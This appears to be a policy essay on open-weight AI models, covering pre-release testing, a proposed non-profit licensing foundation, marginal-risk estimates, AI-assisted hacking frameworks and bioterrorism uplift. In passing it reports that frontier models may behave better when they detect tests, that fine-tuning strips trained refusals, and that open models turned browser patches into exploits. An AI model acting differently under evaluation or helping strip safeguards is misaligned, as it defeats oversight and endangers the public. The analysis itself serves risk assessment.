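Evaluators may miss an ability that a determined attacker will find later, with more time or better tools. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in tests than in use. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him and cites a similar admission from Anthropic, which could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

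Zhang blames part of the problem on vague assumptions about the attacker. A model that is no help to a novice working alone for a weekend might greatly help five trained biologists with a laboratory and a year. If evaluators don't specify which attacker they mean, their results are hard to interpret or compare with others'. Zhang wants them to state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before the test, as medical researchers register a trial in advance. This would make the results clearer, though evaluators could still choose the wrong attacker.

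Tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Hardly any model near the frontier will pass if developers must prove that it is safe, but some dangerous models will get through if regulators must prove that they are dangerous. Özcan and colleagues lean towards putting the burden on developers, since they would open a model only on credible evidence that its maker can effectively reduce the risks. Anthropic has not said where it would put the burden.

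Imperfect tests are still worth having because they catch the most obvious dangers. They can also calm exaggerated fears. In July, for example, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 was much less able to carry out an attack than the best closed models.

### Whether thresholds favour the largest companies

The charge of regulatory capture has some basis. Thorough testing is expensive, and a lower threshold for open models would stop their developers from giving away some abilities that closed developers could still sell. Anthropic replies that it wants the same tests for its own models and an exemption for less capable ones. The exemption would spare most startups and universities, but not Moonshot AI or Z.ai, whose models are close to the frontier.

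The threshold could also become a ban in practice. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so they soon reach any fixed threshold that closed models have already passed. Alexander finds Anthropic's position ambiguous for this reason. The company supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

One way to avoid this is to compare each model with what people can already obtain. OpenAI did so before publishing gpt-oss, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard keeps shifting, because each release makes the next look less dangerous by comparison. Seger and colleagues, like Tse and colleagues, favour relaxing the threshold only as society's defences improve.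 Somebody then has to decide when they have improved enough. Both open and closed developers could gain or lose a great deal of money from that decision, which is a good reason to give it to a public body.

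## The case for a large foundation that licenses data and models

The arguments over open release and testing are mostly about what companies should do with models they have already built. Supporters of the third view want to change who builds them. They propose a large non-profit that would gather training data with the data owners' permission, train models on it, and license both the data and the models to commercial developers.

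No single publication appears to set out this whole plan, so readers have to piece the details together from existing projects, chiefly GPT-NL and Project Tapestry. GPT-NL is a Dutch language model built by TNO, an applied research organisation, with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs Project Tapestry, an attempt to train models jointly across several countries.

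### How the foundation would work

Suppose a newspaper group owns forty years of articles, and a start-up wants to sell a research assistant to law firms. The foundation first agrees terms with the newspaper group. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists what data contributors must describe, including where the data came from, who owns it, whether it contains personal information, which country's law applies and what uses they permit.

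Tapestry's planners considered four arrangements for using an owner's data when they met in Paris in May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. The owner could let anyone share the data or, as a newspaper probably would, let the consortium train on it but not pass it on. The owner could also train the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the weights, or use the data only in a private version of the model.

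GPT-NL has an agreement of this kind with the Dutch association of commercial news publishers. The developers expected the articles to double the high-quality Dutch text in their training data, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). According to TNO's *GPT-NL*, suppliers are promised part of the revenue in return, and a say in the model's future through a body called the Content Board. The Dutch national library, KB, joined the board after supplying out-of-copyright texts.

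The foundation then cleans the data and trains a model. GPT-NL's developers remove personal information, confidential and harmful material, and duplicates before training. Developers also need good records. Hector Liu, of the K2 project in Abu Dhabi, told Tapestry's planners that a government might later want to trace a model's behaviour back to one collection of data, or remove that collection's influence. Removing it is harder. A publisher can withdraw its articles from GPT-NL, but the developers can't retrain the model every time one does. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the developers will keep paying the publisher until a new version comes out.

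Next, the foundation decides separately whether to publish, license or withhold each part of the work. GPT-NL's developers publish their code and a detailed description of the data, but release the weights only under a controlled licence. A foundation could use the testing that Tse and colleagues recommend to decide what to do with the weights. It could publish those of a green-zone model, license a yellow-zone model to approved companies and keep a red-zone model to itself.

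To apply for a licence, the start-up says who it is and what it plans to build, pays a fee and accepts conditions. According to IO+, professional users of GPT-NL will pay such a fee, and part of it will go to the suppliers of data. The start-up can license the model and fine-tune its weights for legal research, or license only the data and train its own model.

The foundation has much less control over what a data customer builds, because it never holds the resulting weights. A good dataset can also spread quickly. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects. One, from the Chinese institute BAAI, said outside developers had trained more than 130 models within three months on a dataset the institute gave away. A paid dataset would spread more slowly, but the foundation would have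 to write any conditions on the models trained with it into the data contract.

After the sale, licensees report faults and misuse to the foundation. It warns the other licensees, sends out corrected versions and ends the licences of those who break the terms.

### Free weights and licensed weights

This outline covers two versions of the proposal that people often confuse.

In one version, the foundation pools money, data and expertise and gives the weights to everybody, as any other open developer would. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, did this in December 2026 when it published the weights, training code, logs and much of the data for Prelude 9B (WATTBA, *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt*, 2026). The AI Alliance also uses Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, for the models it manages. The Open Source Initiative's call for investment in American open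 models fits this version too.

This version may produce better-documented models, but it adds no control over misuse. The foundation would know no more about the people running its model than Moonshot AI knows about the people running Kimi K3. An attacker could remove its model's safeguards in the same way.

In the other version, only licensees receive the weights. GPT-NL is the nearest real example. Its developers say that a controlled licence lets them know who uses the model and tell those users about changes, such as when a supplier withdraws its data. They designed the licence mainly to protect data owners' rights, and nobody has tested it against determined criminals. Still, a foundation that knows who holds its weights can refuse an applicant, warn every user about a flaw, and begin an investigation with its list of licensees when something goes wrong.

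Licensing removes part of what makes open models attractive, because users need permission and so depend on the body that grants it. A foundation that picks its licensees also can't meet the usual definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against any person, group or field of work. Approval can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to what they would do with a model. An employee of the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for Meta's Llama models because his identity papers placed him in mainland China.

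Christopher Nguyễn, Tapestry's chief architect, calls one of its principles "anti-capture", meaning that participants should never have a model "yanked" from them because somebody else changed strategy. But a foundation that wants to stop misuse needs to be able to take a model away. Stronger protections for licensees would leave it less able to act against one who turns out to be dangerous.

Control also weakens as the number of licensees grows, since a single leak makes the weights permanently public. If, for illustration, each licensee independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* licensees, or about 18% with 20 licensees and 87% with 200. A foundation that depends on licence fees therefore has a financial reason to add licensees, even though having fewer would better protect the weights.

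The foundation could avoid most of this risk by running the model on its own computers and selling access. GPT-NL's developers are also working on a hosted service. But for customers who use only that service, the model is closed, even though a non-profit owns it.

The benefit of controlling weights depends on which other models are available. An attacker who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today has no reason to apply to a foundation for a weaker model. Licensing would reduce misuse if, unlike today, the foundation's model were more capable than the free ones or other developers had stopped publishing their weights, perhaps because governments required it or because the foundation had taken their customers.

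A foundation doesn't have to choose one version permanently. The AI Alliance's rules let its boards depart from the standard licence when somebody raises a concern about safe use. A foundation that normally gives its weights away could therefore restrict a particular model, if its board acts before publication.

### What a foundation could do better

The best argument for a foundation is that somebody would remain responsible for a model after its release. Earlier research summarised by Linåker and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face concentrate on a new model and then move on to the next. Maintenance tends to focus on improving performance, whereas developers of ordinary open-source projects spend more effort fixing faults. A foundation with permanent staff could keep correcting a model that is no longer popular. If it licensed the weights, it could also contact everyone who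 had the old version.

A licensing foundation would also give people a single place to report misuse. Someone who finds a fraud ring using an altered open-weight model may now have to contact the original developer, the person who altered it, a model hub and a hosting service, and any of them may say that another is responsible. A foundation could collect these reports and notice when several products had failed in the same way. This advantage is still hypothetical, because no existing body has shown such a system working on a large scale. A foundation that gave its weights away could also receive reports, but it would have little power to act on them.

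Sharing the cost is easier to defend because groups already do it. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations worked on BLOOM through the BigScience Workshop, and the French government subsidised the project's supercomputer time. In Tapestry's first experiments, completed in September 2026, sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging weights, without moving any training data.

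Those experiments also revealed practical limits. For the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse when the sites merged their weights half as often. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Members with weak hardware may therefore have little influence on the shared model. The developers also trained models on culturally specific texts. This changed how the models answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how they behaved in open-ended use, which would disappoint countries that joined to get a model suited to their own culture.

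Documented data would help both companies that fear copyright claims and researchers who want to know what a model has learned. GPT-NL's developers are unusually strict about data. They use only material they have positive permission to use and in principle leave out the open web, even Wikipedia, according to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. This lowers the model's quality somewhat. Apertus, a Swiss model, beat GPT-NL on all four tests compared in Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. Its makers do use the web but remove whatever its owners have opted out of AI training.

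A foundation could also work on data without training any models. Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure* includes a proposal for a collection of digitised books that libraries would govern and AI developers could train on. The AI Alliance already catalogues trustworthy datasets, as its *Open Foundation Models and Datasets* explains.

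The remaining reason is independence. People who download a company's weights have no say in its choice of training data or aims, as the AI Alliance points out, and they rely on the company to keep publishing. A foundation could give its users a vote on these decisions. A neutral foundation also makes it easier for rivals to cooperate, as the Linux Foundation (2025) argues. The National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that competing organisations had worked together through it because it could not favour any of them.

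A foundation that is independent of companies can still be subject to government orders or rely on government funding. The American export-control order that shut down Claude Fable 5 could also have applied to a non-profit in the United States. GPT-NL's product manager says that the organisations behind it will never become American companies, but they depend on Dutch public money.

### The nearest existing bodies

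Current AI has the most money behind it. Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that the French government, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic groups endowed it in February 2025. The MacArthur Foundation, another backer, announced an initial $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Seventeen months later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put total commitments at a little over $400 million and reported that Current AI had only just started spending. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers are funders, not investors, so they expect no financial return. Current AI therefore does not need to sell licences, but it will have to raise money much faster to reach its goal.

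The Sentient Foundation, a smaller funder, supports open-source developers with a $42 million programme of grants and investments (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*).

The Open Model Initiative is a reason to be cautious about promised models, because it does not seem to have released the one it announced. Three companies that make tools for AI-generated images, Invoke, CivitAI and Comfy Org, founded it in response to restrictive licences, and the Linux Foundation (2024) adopted it that August. The initiative planned to have a steering committee drawn from the community govern it, and to release an early version of a model by the end of the year. A later account of its first phase by Zhipeng Huang, who chairs its technical committee, describes working groups and areas of focus but no released model. The second phase covers training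 recipes, shared tests and a public contest to train image models faster.

The initiative had also promised irrevocable licences with no "deletion clauses", which require a user to delete a model when the licence ends. But a foundation that controls access to its weights would need such clauses.

Mozilla and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, announced their initiative in September 2026 with the Canadian government's support. Mozilla contributed $5 million, and the hardware company Hypertec added $1 million for the first year. They are writing an open standard and software that lets a hospital or a small manufacturer run existing open models on its own machines. They are not building a new model. Their work would help a foundation's customers, but the foundation would still have to find its own data and models.

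The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains models and publishes its OLMo family with the training data and code. Mozilla notes that the Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Both organizations resemble the version of the foundation that gives everything away. Antoine Bosselut, who works on Apertus, advised Tapestry's planners that a coalition needs a purpose beyond producing another model, and a supply of data and tests that will also serve later models.

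Tapestry is at an early stage. The AI Alliance plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find enough computing power, data and capital. The alliance says it can raise some of the money through its trade association.

GPT-NL comes closest to the complete design, but it is tiny, with a public budget of €13.5 million and about 25 staff. Five pilots began in early 2026, but the Dutch interior ministry financed three, and TNO and the forensic institute ran the other two, so they provide little evidence about outside demand. By November, the news publisher DPG Media was testing the model in a newsroom.

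The suppliers' income is also uncertain. Wolters Kluwer asks whether the rights holders will get paid. The question is reasonable because, under the subsidy's terms, the fees for the weights are meant to recover running costs, which may leave little to share.

| Body | Parts of the design it has | Main parts it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Large donations, and funding for datasets | A large model to license, and licence fees |
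| Open Model Initiative | A neutral host and a technical committee | A released model |
| Mozilla and Mila | Software for running models privately | Data and models of its own |
| Ai2 | Trained models with published data | Licence fees, and control over who holds the weights |
| Swiss AI Initiative | A trained model, published data and public computing power | Licence fees, and control over who holds the weights |
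| Project Tapestry | Joint training, and terms for private data | A finished base model, and capital for a large one |
| GPT-NL | Permission for its data, licence fees and known users | Scale, and proven demand |

### Who would run it

Linåker and colleagues found five ways of governing open model projects. A single company may run the project, as Meta does with Llama, or a single research institute may, as Ai2 does. Several institutes may share the work under a grant. Volunteers may build a model led by either a non-profit or a company. None of the five is a foundation financed by licence fees, but each has weaknesses that such a foundation could also have.

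Large members could capture such a foundation. BigScience had volunteers from 250 organisations, but Hugging Face supplied between 12 and 45 full-time staff, was the only one to deal with the supercomputer's administrators, and had the final say. Ai2 makes its own decisions, but Linåker and colleagues think its partners and donors have soft power because it relies on them. IBM and Meta, which both develop models, were the first co-chairs of the board of the AI Alliance's trade association, and fee-paying members shape the association's policy positions, according to the AI Alliance.

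Limits on each member's votes and contributions would help, and so would board seats for data suppliers and the public. Tapestry relies partly on technology, since each member keeps its own data and its own version of the model. But somebody still has to review members' updates and decide which ones go into the shared model, which gives that person or group a good deal of power over what the model learns.

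Charitable status is no guarantee either. OpenAI began as a non-profit. Fortune (2026) reported that the non-profit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million after it created a for-profit company in 2019. An agreement in October 2025 left the non-profit's board in charge of the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), which considers that restructuring a major loss for the public, writes that a committee of the board "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. A licensing foundation would face similar financial pressure, because it would lose a fee for every applicant it refused. Refusing would be easier if an endowment paid its safety staff, so that their salaries didn't depend on sales.

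A foundation may also be slow. A developer from the research group EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience was "done by committee" and that this took a lot of work and time. Institutes have delays too. AI Singapore, for example, is part of a university and needs a contract for most outside contributions. When the best open model is about three months behind the best closed one, a three-month wait for a board to approve a training run would double the gap.

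EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions on the software that thousands of people rely on, while volunteers run their own projects. A foundation could sensibly do something similar, letting its members set the budget and general policy while a small staff decides on training, releases and emergencies. This would make decisions faster, but members would have to trust the staff with the most important ones.

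Liability is harder to solve. A publisher who thinks the foundation misused its articles, or a victim of a crime committed with the foundation's model, would have an obvious organisation to sue. This would make the foundation accountable, but it might not survive one large judgment. Giving the weights away under Apache 2.0 offers some protection, since that licence disclaims liability as far as the law allows. But a foundation that checks its licensees would find it harder to deny responsibility for their conduct. It would need insurance and large reserves, and perhaps a government guarantee.

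Competition law is a further difficulty. The AI Alliance tells the leaders of its formal meetings to remind participants that competitors may not exchange confidential information or agree to restrain competition. If a foundation's members included several AI companies and it refused a licence to one of their rivals, the refusal could look like collusion. Patents also need separate treatment. The Shared AI License Foundation licenses its members' patents on AI technology but does not supply data or weights.

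Finally, a successful foundation would concentrate power. If it held the only large collection of cleared data and the best model that others could build on, its staff would decide which companies could enter the market, and a flaw in its model would affect all of their products. Published criteria and an independent appeals process would protect applicants from unfair refusals. Several competing foundations would protect them better, but a dangerous applicant refused by one could try another unless the foundations shared their reasons for refusing.

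## How much an open release adds to the harm attackers can do

Marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools such as closed models, older software and web search, is a better measure of a release's effect than a count of every crime in which somebody used an open-weight model. That count would overstate the effect, because people broke into computers, ran frauds and tried to make poisons long before language models existed. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk in 2024 because earlier studies of the dangers made differing assumptions and seldom compared open models with the alternatives.

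### Attempts, successes and severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to break into hospital networks 200 times a year and succeed 1% of the time, or twice a year. A developer then publishes a model that raises the success rate to 1.5%. Three attacks now succeed each year, so the release has added one. If the model also makes attacks so cheap that criminals attempt 300 a year, an average of 4.5 succeed and the release has added 2.5.

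Investigators might find traces of the model in all of the successful attacks, but two a year would have succeeded without it, so counting them all would overstate the harm the release added. Tests of a model's skill can understate that harm. They can help estimate the rise in the success rate, which by itself adds one attack, but not how many more people will try.

Attacks can also become more damaging. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller conflicts could worsen the dangers of AI, divides the expected harm from terrorism into how often attacks are attempted, how often they succeed and how severe each one is. If each hospital attack also did 20% more damage, the yearly harm would equal that of 5.4 attacks at the old severity, and the release would have added the equivalent of 3.4.

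### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the danger of open models and applied them to two kinds of misuse, as things stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws they can exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
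| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Organisations use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Social media platforms take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| Evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | Vast numbers of images, including some from models that users have fine-tuned on a particular person |
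| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can search their own systems with the same tools | Hard, because the models run on a laptop or phone, though platforms can remove the specially tuned ones |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing old models even if new ones are safer |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The evidence on imagery is clearer because the picture is itself the harm, so someone with a suitable model doesn't also need a laboratory or a way into a guarded network. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that computer-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police. But these harms come from image generators, so they are weak evidence of how much risk a language model such as Kimi K3 adds.

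Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. These six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not call them wrong. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet.

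The framework does not settle whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the added harm against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small additions build up

The small risks that worry Tse and colleagues can add up quickly. Suppose that ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the total harm by 5% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the total harm has risen by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator who approved every release because it added only 5% would have allowed that whole increase.

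The obvious remedy, comparing every model with the situation before the first release, holds the tenth developer responsible for what the other nine did. If the tenth developer alone had not released its model, total harm would have been lower by only about 8% of the original level. That figure is the right one for a single developer deciding what to do, while a government writing a rule for all ten should use the larger figure, measured from before the first release. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk require a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

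### How far open models trail at hacking

The evidence on hacking has changed a lot since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. Both estimates are longer than the three months Raschka measured on a general index.

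The gap may be wider on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, whose July tests showed Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models, used ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 failed at the most difficult levels but still did better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so an attacker would not have had to remove them.

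These lags show how long a head start defenders get, provided that closed providers keep attackers away from their models. They do not measure harm directly. An open model adds little if attackers can already use a closed model with the same skill, but if they can't, its release may give them that skill for the first time.

Epoch AI has also shown that attackers could use an open model to turn security fixes into attacks. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who compares it with the old code can work out what the flaw was. GLM-5.3, the model that Z.ai held back for two weeks, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and required only one click from the victim.

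This complicates the argument that AI helps defenders by finding flaws faster, because more repairs also give attackers more clues, at least until users install the updates. The team behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). However, the Firefox result shows only that an open model can do the work. Estimating the marginal risk also requires knowing how much it would cost to have a skilled person or a closed model do it.

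### What the official warnings attribute to open models

On 3 November 2026 the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the number of incidents could rise to unprecedented levels within months. Martin said at the time that experts had not yet observed attackers exploiting more flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Victims' reports may have taken some weeks to come in, or the two statements may have been about different things.

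The NCSC blog post with the second warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let a language model operate hacking tools by itself, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Security professionals built them to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework attracting most attention, to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

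According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Illegal resellers sell access to closed models without the provider's authorisation. The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used open models or how many used resellers.

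On 1 December the agency issued another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after AISI tested two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the models solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted flaw. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The result is not evidence of what open models can do now. But if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, people may be able to download one with similar skill by about the middle of 2027. Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest tasks suggest it could take longer.

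The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the wording comes from a presidential order to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI said that attackers had been running such campaigns since at least October, against targets that included government and law enforcement. Skinner adds that another federal agency, which helps organisations respond to attacks, had dealt with "numerous" cases. The FBI says defenders can recognise Artex by its bursts of traffic and the names it gives to files. Those signs identify the framework, which an attacker could run with either an open or a closed model.

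Only the NCSC's November warning connects open models with actual attacks, and it gives resold access to closed models as an alternative. If attackers can run Artex equally well with a downloaded model or a resold account, removing just one would stop few attacks, so each would appear to add almost nothing, even though removing both might stop many. A closed provider can shut down a resold account once it finds it, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. An open release therefore adds more to the harm attackers can do as closed providers get better at keeping them out.

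### Whether defenders can keep up

The NCSC doesn't think AI has given attackers new kinds of attack. It says they are exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that the typical attacker could already get. The software now works quickly, searches thoroughly and costs little to run. In the hospital example, this would mean more attempts and probably a higher success rate.

The agency also thinks that good ordinary security would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen. The frameworks are currently easy to detect because they create a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, though future versions might be stealthier. Automated attackers tend to combine several small mistakes in how a network is set up, so the FBI likewise recommends fixing those that lead to important systems. It also recommends that systems cancel stolen passwords automatically, because an attack may move too fast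 for staff to respond.

But defenders may find it harder than attackers to use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use it as freely. He does not consider autonomous defensive systems mature enough to rely on. An attacker can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't let one disconnect the wrong machine. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts also leaned towards attackers having a short-term advantage.

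In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. If Chismon is right, their judgement is out of date.

### Testing what open models add in biology

Very few people have attempted biological attacks, so most of the evidence comes from tests. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls it crucial to test an open model after fine-tuning it for harm, and Tse and colleagues also recommend this testing.

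Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Zhang summarises a comparison of models on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that people seldom write down. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model. Two models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

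How much gpt-oss added depends on the baseline. OpenAI accepted that the release could add some biological capability, but judged the addition small compared with what existing open models already provided. The addition would have been much larger compared with a world in which nobody could download a model this good. Every developer except the first to publish such a model can use the comparison with existing models.

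A high test score doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models did not give significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet does. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, in which case blocking later steps could do more to prevent attacks.

Those studies are old, and they looked at access to information. A beginner with complete instructions may still fail because the cells die or the virus doesn't grow, and a search engine is little help in working out why. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain biological agents sooner. By the middle of 2025, leading models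 outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But that test only scores answers to questions, and a beginner still has to carry out the advice with real equipment. Trials that give some novices a model and others only the internet are a more direct test, especially if the novices do the laboratory work themselves.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation (*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, 2025). Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic that would kill millions, so a typical year would have far fewer deaths.

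The estimate compares a world with such open models to one where there are none and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If those safeguards are poor, attackers can get help from closed models anyway, so open models add less to the harm. The estimate is also for the combined effect of all open models above the threshold. Once one is available, a second with the same abilities would add much less.

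Greenblatt puts the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His estimate of 100,000 deaths would require an increase of about 0.33 points if it came only from pandemics of that size. The rest of his total may come partly from rarer and worse possibilities. He mentions that early incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

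He values the yearly loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. Even so, he thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about AI systems taking control from humans. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over all outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks both effects would reduce the chance of a takeover.

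A rough calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. If open weights reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000, they would prevent as many deaths as a year of added bioterrorism would cause. If the expected toll were a thousand times smaller, open weights would have to reduce it by about 6% to prevent the same number of deaths, which is a lot to expect from outside research and public awareness.

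Greenblatt does not campaign for releasing these models, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. He also doesn't think that people who are mainly worried about an AI takeover should campaign against release. He would change his mind about models that could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or that could copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. He also thinks the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

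Some of the danger could be reduced without restricting models. Companies make DNA to order, and Greenblatt thinks strict checks on their orders and customers could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs. The checks would be less effective against models that can help design new weapons.

### Doubts about bioterrorism

Scott Alexander observes that the median biological attack by non-state groups kills nobody, which suggests that capable bioterrorists are rare. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the think tank CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If these sources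 are right, tests that concentrate on biology may miss much of the harm that open models add.

Greenblatt's estimate could still be right, because it depends on a rare disaster rather than a typical attack. A reader of his post estimated that epidemics since 1900 have killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year, or about 2.4 million people at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths a year would raise that by about 4%. This comparison gives a sense of the estimate's scale but doesn't show whether the estimate is right.

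Experience will not settle the matter quickly either. If open models had a 0.3% chance of causing a pandemic each year, there would still be a 97% chance of ten years without one. Years without such a pandemic are therefore weak evidence against Greenblatt. Failed plots could be more informative, because they would show how many people attempt attacks and where they get stuck.

A major attack would also provide evidence. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may occur. Publishing these predictions in advance will make it harder for people to interpret the attack to suit the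 views they already hold.

The nine predictions describe how an attack would happen, so even if they all come true, they will not show how likely attacks are. To learn how much an open release had added to the harm, investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used and whether they could have carried out the attack without it.

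## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

The harm a release adds depends partly on whether the model's safeguards still work after people download it. A closed model's account checks and filters run on the provider's computers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, and the developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Developers can publish their filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing. An honest business may well use the filters, but an attacker won't, so after release a developer can count only on what training has put into the weights or kept out of them.

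Fine-tuning can undo trained refusals because the model usually still contains the information it was trained not to give. Tse and colleagues warn that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a hospital that trains a model on its own notes may weaken them without knowing it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

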